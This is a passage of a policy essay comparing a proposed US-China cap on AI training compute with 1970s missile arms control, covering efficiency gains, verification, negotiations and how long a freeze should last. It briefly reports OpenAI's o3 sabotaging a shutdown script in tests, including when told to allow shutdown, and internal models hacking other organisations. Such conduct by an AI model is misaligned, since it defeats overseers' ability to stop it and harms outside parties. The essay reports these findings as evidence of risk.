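Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues investigated it by training small language models with older and newer components and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

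The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain was 352-fold. This switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

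If most algorithmic progress is like this, a cap would slow AI progress more than the simple arithmetic suggests. Some of what looks like new algorithmic progress is an older method producing larger gains as training runs grow, and a cap would stop that growth. Researchers might also overlook a method that works well only above the cap, because they couldn't test it there. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

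I would not rely on that result for a cap near the frontier. The study's largest models had 29 million parameters, compared with as many as a trillion in recent open models, and its coverage ends in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 8,000 times the 2023 compute budget used in the study. Developers would keep every gain available at that scale and have plenty of compute to test new ideas.

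Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how to correct estimates of algorithmic progress for scale. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain looks like a factor of 3.3. But with only the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match an old-style run of 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. The lower figure is the relevant one under a cap, because training compute can't grow.

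Davidson guesses that the correction is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute does not grow much in that time. But small differences in yearly growth compound. Over five years, a yearly factor of 3.3 gives about 400-fold growth, while a factor of 2.5 gives about 100-fold.

### Would a cap slow the research itself?

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to use them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the pace of discovery depends on how much compute companies use for experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find. In such a model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

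A cap on the size of each run would not slow research on algorithms, because it does not limit the number of runs. A company with enough chips for ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could do a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP instead. If the cap stopped the company from starting one large run, it would have more compute left for experiments, and research on algorithms might even speed up. To slow that research, governments would also have to limit the supply of chips.

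AI models now do some of the research on better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute used to run these AI researchers from the compute used for experiments. A shortage of either could hold back progress if companies cannot make up for it with more of the other, but a cap on training runs limits neither.

### Most Claude models of 2026 would have been legal

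On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This total includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

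A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have permitted most of a leading company's models in a year of very fast progress, though it might still have stopped the strongest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of late 2025 used five times this cap. But if better methods made training six times as efficient each year, they would make up for a fivefold cut in compute in about 11 months.

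The disclosure also suggests that the same cap would not affect every developer equally. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, it could build a better model with the same number of operations, much as the Soviet Union's larger missiles could carry more warheads per launcher. Companies usually keep their training methods secret, so governments negotiating a cap would not know how large this advantage was.

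IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers, a tenth of the figure it had previously supported. Lowering a threshold for oversight is easier than lowering a cap, because a company whose model crosses the lower threshold has to accept more scrutiny, whereas under a cap it could not train the model at all.

### Lowering the cap each year

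A falling cap would deal with the problem most directly, but governments would have to agree on how fast it should fall. Suppose they cut it sixfold a year and efficiency grows only threefold a year. After five years, the largest permitted run would use 1/32 as much effective compute as at the start. If efficiency grows twelvefold a year instead, it would use 32 times as much. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP may save less at 10²², in which case the cap could fall more slowly.

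A very low cap is also difficult to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about nine days. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if efficiency kept rising, for example once a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

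A low initial cap gains some time, though perhaps not much. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their proposed limit. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer could have matched R1 within that limit about nine months later.

In the 1970s nobody proposed cutting launchers to make up for MIRVs, because the cuts would have been so large. At its 1977 average of warheads per launcher, the United States would have had to scrap about three-quarters of its launchers to return to its 1970 warhead total. Proposals for AI tend to assume instead that governments will raise the cap as safety improves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) plans for a series of gradual increases but accepts that even a low cap would not pause AI development, because data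 and algorithms would keep improving. On the sixfold estimate, leaving a cap unchanged for a year relaxes it as much as raising it sixfold at the start would have done.

### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. It would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. They intend the ban to be narrow, but it would cover some machine learning research and could expand.

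Without such a restriction, companies could keep discovering methods during a freeze and save them for later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang. Somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, and a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a delay can still be worthwhile if it provides more time than the later catch-up takes away.

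The MIRV negotiations are discouraging on this point. The two sides could at least have checked compliance with a ban on flight tests, but a new training method may be a short piece of code on one researcher's computer. The closest equivalent to a flight test is a large experiment. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods show their value only at scale, a limit on large experiments would hold back some important methods. Researchers could still make many small improvements and use methods they had already tested.

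### Counting compute after training

Developers have also improved their models a great deal without larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before answering. A cap that counted only pretraining would have missed that progress.

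Counting later training as well is fairly simple, since it consists of the same kind of operations and Anthropic already includes it in its totals. The compute a model uses in operation is much harder to count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws built around the scale of pretraining fit poorly with this shift to reasoning at the time of use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models use more computation for each answer.

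A limit on all compute in operation would mostly restrict ordinary customers, because a popular chatbot answers an enormous number of questions. The main danger under a freeze is that companies would use their existing models to develop better ones, so Lifland and colleagues would restrict which models companies may use for AI research. An auditor enforcing their proposals would sometimes have to work out which uses of a model count as AI research, and that may be difficult when the same model also writes code for customers.

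### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on common limits based on what a training run produces, as measured by perplexity and other metrics (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next piece of text an average probability of one in eight (using a geometric average) has a perplexity of eight. Better models have lower perplexity, and the logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss that engineers track during a run. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better algorithms. A company that finds a more efficient method reaches the limit sooner and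 has to stop there.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that this stage has alignment problems of its own. As an example of what loss leaves out, Lorica points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

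Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. It might not hold, because a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

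That is close to the earlier result for a compute cap, which would also leave a little over half the usual progress. But under a compute cap, developers could keep improving their pretraining methods and use the improvements immediately, while under a perplexity limit they would have to save them for later, unless governments also restricted the research.

Companies could game a perplexity test, but the problem is probably manageable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks might require reading the company's code and training data. Comparing companies' models is also awkward because they divide text into pieces differently, although Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test. They support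 the proposal even in its simple form, but would prefer one that also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a freeze is meant to limit. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index that includes some private benchmarks, so that companies cannot train their models for the questions. The index would cover improvements from every source, including reasoning and later training.

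But a test can only assess a model that already exists, whereas a compute cap applies before training starts. Scores are also noisy, and they depend on the instructions, tools and computing time that testers give the model. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data in which progress had not accelerated, it still produced a false detection of acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

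Tests would therefore work better for adjusting a compute cap than for replacing one. Every six months, the two governments could test the best models trained under the cap and lower the cap according to how much the models had improved. If the gain was 0.15 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, about what a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency predicts, the cap would fall by a factor of 2.4 using the average value of k, from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That factor could range from 2.1 to 3.5 depending on which Llama family was used to estimate k, so the governments would have to agree on the formula before they saw the results.

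## Would the United States and China accept it, and could they check it?

Both governments signed the Interim Agreement even though it let the Soviet Union have nearly 40 per cent more missile launchers than the United States. Each had advantages to weigh against what it gave up. The Soviet Union also had bigger missiles, while the United States had more warheads, more bombers, and aircraft at bases near Soviet territory. Neither expected to win the arms race outright, because each could destroy the other whatever the exact totals.

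The United States also expected to fall further behind in launchers without a deal. The Soviet Union had been behind in 1964, but it was still building launchers and refused a freeze.

### The American lead

In AI, the United States leads China in computing capacity, which a freeze would count. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Although this compares two sites rather than two countries, the gap is wide. At the same efficiency, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months.

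American companies also have the strongest models. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could have useful talks on AI because the United States was ahead.

China has strengths too, including plentiful electricity, a large share of the world's rare earths and companies that release good models for anyone to download. None of these offsets the American lead in the way that American warheads offset the Soviet advantage in launchers. Electricity cannot train a model without chips, and rare earths are mainly useful as something China can threaten to withhold. Beijing would probably want something else in return for a cap, most obviously looser American controls on chip exports. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries,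 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written after American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, points out that real nuclear negotiations began only when the Soviet Union was close to parity. By that standard, China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1964 than in 1972. ChinaTalk also called it "absurd" to think that either side would restrain itself before AI reached an obvious plateau. That now looks too strong, because the heads of several leading American AI companies have since asked for a slowdown, though neither government has agreed to one.

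### Could one side win?

An extra thousand warheads would not have let either superpower win a nuclear war. A lead in AI might matter much more, because AI models increasingly help develop their successors. If better models speed up research enough, a lead of a few months could grow until the other country cannot catch up.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, considers the possibility that a large lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage. The country behind might then welcome an agreement, but the leader would have no incentive to join. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and their own vulnerability. Daley therefore thinks AI negotiators can borrow the methods of arms control but perhaps not its strategic basis.

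The best reason for a leader to join a freeze is that an AI system nobody can control would be a disaster for both countries, whichever one built it. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that serious talks require both governments to understand this danger, but not to trust each other. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can control its own companies and worries more about an American one rushing out a model under commercial pressure.

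The danger that frontier AI poses to both countries is harder to demonstrate than the nuclear one. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments knew what a missile would do to a city, but nobody knows whether the next large training run will produce an uncontrollable model. A government that thinks the risk is small has little reason to give up a lead.

### Equal caps and unequal caps

Suppose the largest American training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese run used 10²⁶. The first figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs of late 2025, and the second is invented. If a freeze held each country to its own level, American companies could use five times as much compute per training run as Chinese companies for as long as it lasted.

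If both countries capped training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies would have to stop increasing the size of their runs immediately, while Chinese companies could keep increasing theirs. Chinese companies would catch up in 12 to 14 months if they could get the chips and their runs grew four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

An equal cap would therefore bind the United States first, but American companies would still have many more chips for experiments and for running their models. That advantage might help an American president win support for the deal at home. China would get formally equal treatment and a halt to the growth of American training runs.

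A rule that new chips may only replace retired ones would be much harder for China to accept, because it would also preserve the American lead in chips. Negotiators might have to let China add chips up to an agreed total, much as the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union build up to its submarine baseline.

China could also narrow the gap without larger training runs. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is usually cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, so even separate caps might not preserve the American lead in models. Washington would probably want the deal to ban distillation, but compliance would be difficult to check.

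### Permanent second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a deal that limits both sides.

One reply is that a freeze of a few years would require China to accept second place only temporarily. Kissinger defended the unequal launcher numbers of 1972 in much the same way. But the United States was still observing those five-year limits in their fourteenth year, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what would stop a training freeze from also outlasting its term.

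If the United States carries out its trade threat, China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to bring shipments back to appropriate levels. They also extended their trade truce by two months, and Bessent says the United States does not want to separate the two economies, so Beijing might not believe the threat.

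Pressure might still get China to negotiate, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement that needs Chinese cooperation every week. A government that signed only to avoid a trade war would have more reason to obstruct inspectors. Nixon's leverage in 1971 was a missile defence programme that Moscow wanted him to stop. The closest AI equivalents are America's training runs and its chip controls. An offer to limit either would give Beijing a reason to keep the agreement going.

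A lot also depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen without a deal. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders agree with him, they might accept a freeze to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. But Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, and Bessent says this is because China is trying to develop its own. That suggests Beijing expects to catch up, which would give it a reason to wait.

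### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and cap. A launcher has one purpose, but the same AI model can draft a contract, write fraudulent emails and help to design a protein, all without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries are really competing over their industrial base, which includes chips, factories, engineers and electricity. (A closing note discloses that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.)

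They also expect China to cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They argue that China favours controls because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs will last another five to ten years.

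The best answer to the "category error" charge is that a training cap limits the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors would mainly need to know where the large groups of chips are and what they are running, and would not have to count what people do with AI. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on tracking chips, including those already abroad. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they have made a good start on counting them. The answer is weaker inside China, where inspectors would need Beijing's permission, which export controls do not require.

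Dodge and Hochberg show that the present chip export controls leak badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks on this scale do more damage to a policy of denying China chips than to a high cap on training, because breaking a high cap takes thousands of chips working together.

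Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table scales this up to the number of chips needed for a secret three-month run, and gives their cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

| Cap | H100 chips needed to reach it in three months | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 128 | $4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,280 | $40 million |
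| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,800 | $400 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 64,000 | $2 billion |

These numbers are underestimates, because they assume chips run at their full rated speed, which never happens in real training. A smuggling ring could plausibly supply 128 chips, but 64,000 would be very hard to hide. A cap near the frontier is therefore much easier to enforce than the low cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

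The Soviet Union largely kept to the Interim Agreement's launcher limits, although Dodge and Hochberg describe its record on arms control treaties as extremely poor. They are right that domestic enforcement of an AI training cap would be uneven. An American company that broke the cap would risk exposure by its employees, reporters and the courts. A Chinese company acting with official approval would run less risk, so Washington would need ways of checking that did not depend on Chinese whistleblowers.

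Their article also cites evidence of a danger that chip controls cannot address. Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let testers shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg still want the United States to move as fast as possible. Their policy makes sense if Chinese power is the main danger, but it does not protect against an American company building a model it cannot control.

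Their argument about economic cost is stronger. A cap on training would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies and their customers, whereas halting silo construction took nothing from civilian industry. Both governments would therefore be under constant pressure to loosen the cap.

### What can outsiders see?

A satellite photograph of a missile silo showed where it was and what it was for. Satellites can photograph a data centre just as easily, and its power supply gives some idea of its size, but nobody can tell from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

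The nearest AI equivalent to the 1972 freeze would be a ban on building large data centres, which satellites could check quite well. But the ban would also hold back every ordinary use of AI, so neither government is likely to accept it. A cap on training would be harder to check because it requires information from inside the data centres.

As a demanding test case, Daley describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and ban undeclared runs. This is weaker than a cap because it only gives each side warning of what the other is doing, so it should be easier to accept. Most of the methods for verifying it would also work for a cap.

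The checks would start with each country listing its advanced chips and their locations, which would establish an upper limit on how much training it could do. National laws would then require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep usage records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly controlled technical body would compare these records with the chip lists.

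For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its records account for only 60 million, the missing 12 million would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Three such months would be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the figures were inconsistent, the joint body could ask for managed access, a visit under rules that protect some of the host's secrets. Daley wants the two sides to agree in advance on what would count as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Future chips might also use cryptography to prove how a company had used them without revealing its training methods.

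The chip inventories may be the weakest part of verification. Nvidia's sales records are a good starting point for counting American chips, but China is trying to replace those chips with its own. Inspectors would therefore also need production records from Chinese chip factories, or they would miss a growing share of the country's computing power.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. A missile silo took so long to dig that satellites could photograph it many times before it was ready. A training run can finish in a few months, and inspectors who discover it afterwards can prove a violation but cannot undo it.

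### Better checks reveal more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. An underground explosion could not always be distinguished from an earthquake with instruments alone, so verification required inspectors, who could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

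Daley argues from this episode that every extra assurance may give away something valuable. Limiting what inspectors see protects secrets but leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. AI tools for analysing the records would make this worse, because they would help inspectors not only find violations but also infer information the records were never meant to reveal.

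Training records would reveal a good deal about a company's methods and plans. If an inspector learned that a company used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model whose test scores are public, a rival that obtained this figure could compare it with the scores and estimate how efficient the company's methods are. That is among the things AI companies most want to hide. The dates and sizes of training runs would also show when to expect the company's next model.

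The Interim Agreement exposed little that was new because each side checked it with its own satellites, which were going to photograph the other's missile fields anyway. An AI agreement could reduce exposure by having the joint body report only whether a run was under the cap. Both governments would then have to trust the body and its equipment, and some uncertainty would remain. A cap near the frontier would also help, since inspectors could ignore small discrepancies.

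### Who else would have to take part?

Governments owned the launchers covered by the 1972 agreement, but private companies own most of the chips that a training cap would cover, and some of those companies want a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. Both paused training that summer after their internal models hacked other organisations, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. A voluntary pause by one company evidently does not last long while its competitors keep going, so the companies' support would help a government that wanted a cap, but it could not replace the cap.

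Chip makers would matter almost as much as developers, because the inventories would be based on chip production records. Daley notes that a working system would also need cooperation from states that host many chips or sell cloud computing. Otherwise a company could run its training abroad. In 1972 the two superpowers could leave out Britain and France, which had few submarines, but a single large data centre in a third country could be enough to break an AI cap.

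Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be the hardest to include in a freeze. A cap can stop a company from training a larger model, but the company cannot control what other people do with weights it has already released. Thousands of users could keep improving a released model with small training runs that no inspector would notice. Chinese companies have made open-weight models central to their strategy, and Xi has praised openness in AI. According to the Center for American Progress, an unpublished US scheme for reviewing frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight ones. A freeze would probably need a separate rule on releasing the weights of models near the cap.

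### Where the talks stand

The two governments are talking about AI but have not publicly proposed a limit on training. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 8 September he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Shortly before that, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster set out two conditions for AI talks. The two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. The Chinese side also suggested joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress saw this as an opening and urged the United States to ask China directly whether it would consider pacing AI development.

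The first AI dialogue took place that month as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

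The incident channel is a useful step, and it was first on the Center for American Progress's list of goals for the talks. But it only gives warning of trouble and does not slow either side down. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

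Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with an equal cap. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.

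## How long should an AI freeze last, and how should it end?

The Interim Agreement's timetable suited weapons that took years to build, but AI models improve much faster. METR, a group that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. The best public models have reached a time horizon of about 27 hours.

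| Interval in the 1970s | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signing to entry into force | 130 days | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| Signing to the first American compliance questions | About 2½ years | 8.3 | About 320 times |
| Full term of the agreement | 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

These figures only extend a recent trend. The last row is a good reason not to trust the trend very far, because a task 100,000 times as long as 27 hours would take one person more than 1,300 years of full-time work.

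A freeze might also slow the trend. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, models under a fixed compute cap would improve at a little over half the usual pace. If growth in task length slowed by the same proportion, task length would double about nine times in five years instead of nearly seventeen.

But the pace can also increase. In another assessment, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, which a cap on training runs would not stop.

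### What six weeks of delay bought

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

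Even a real pause of this kind gains very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff and AI models could keep finding better methods during the six weeks, so the delayed run would start with those improvements and produce a better model than a run begun on time.

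Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

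*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research itself by capping the share of a company's compute used to improve AI capabilities. In its illustrative example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up.

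| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late (Lifland) | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
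| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so they are not independent. Lifland also says there is high uncertainty about the 60–90-day wait. But the general pattern is plausible, because a company that cannot do one kind of work will move its staff and chips to another.

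A two-year cap on training runs would have the same weakness. On Ho and colleagues' scale, each year of the cap would put the best models about 0.25 units further behind where they would otherwise have been. After two years the gap would be 0.5 units, so the cap would have delayed the best models by only about 11 months of normal progress.

### How long is long enough?

People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it needs to last. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants AI development to slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

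Scher and colleagues would set no end date for the halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. Governments would also need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrations of power. An open-ended halt can end sooner if these problems turn out to be easier than expected.

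But a two-country freeze may not hold that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. *The Closing Window* adds that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

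Two years is therefore a reasonable term for a simple US-Chinese cap, provided both governments use it to set up something stronger. Larsen and Dean want to use their one-year delay the same way. Two years would be a tight schedule, since SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and SALT II more than six.

### What a good exit condition needs

Finke separates conditions that raise a compute limit from conditions that end the agreement altogether, and judges both by four standards:

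- Accuracy. The condition should reflect whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet its wording without making AI safer, or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place.
- Preservation of sovereignty. A government should have a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- Verifiability. Everyone should be able to tell when the condition has been met.
- Precedent. Governments are more likely to trust an arrangement that has worked before.

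Finke ranks them in that order. A fixed time limit does very well on the last two, since anyone can tell when it expires and many treaties have expiry dates. It does badly on accuracy, because AI may be no safer when the date arrives. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to speed up. Governments might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to press for the outcome they want.

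Conditions based on safety research are more accurate in principle but hard to write. Governments could, for example, require a capable model to withstand a fixed period of attack by paid testers. Finke describes one such test, in which testers spent 3,000 hours in total and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to a public challenge, several people managed it within five days.

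A period without serious AI accidents would be easier to measure. But it would be weak evidence of what would happen after the limit rose, and someone who wanted the freeze to continue could deliberately cause an accident.

None of the eight international agreements that Finke surveys has criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. Finke therefore recommends a five-year freeze, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the freeze by two years or end it.

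The plan improves on the Interim Agreement, which obliged both sides to keep negotiating but gave nobody the job of drafting conditions. It also lets the organisation see how a freeze affects safety research before deciding what to require. But five years is a long time at the present pace of AI, so the organisation should probably produce its first proposals within a year. The plan also postpones the problem of 1977 without solving it, because a government that rejected both the conditions and the extension could still let the freeze end with nothing to replace it.

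### Four months' notice instead of six

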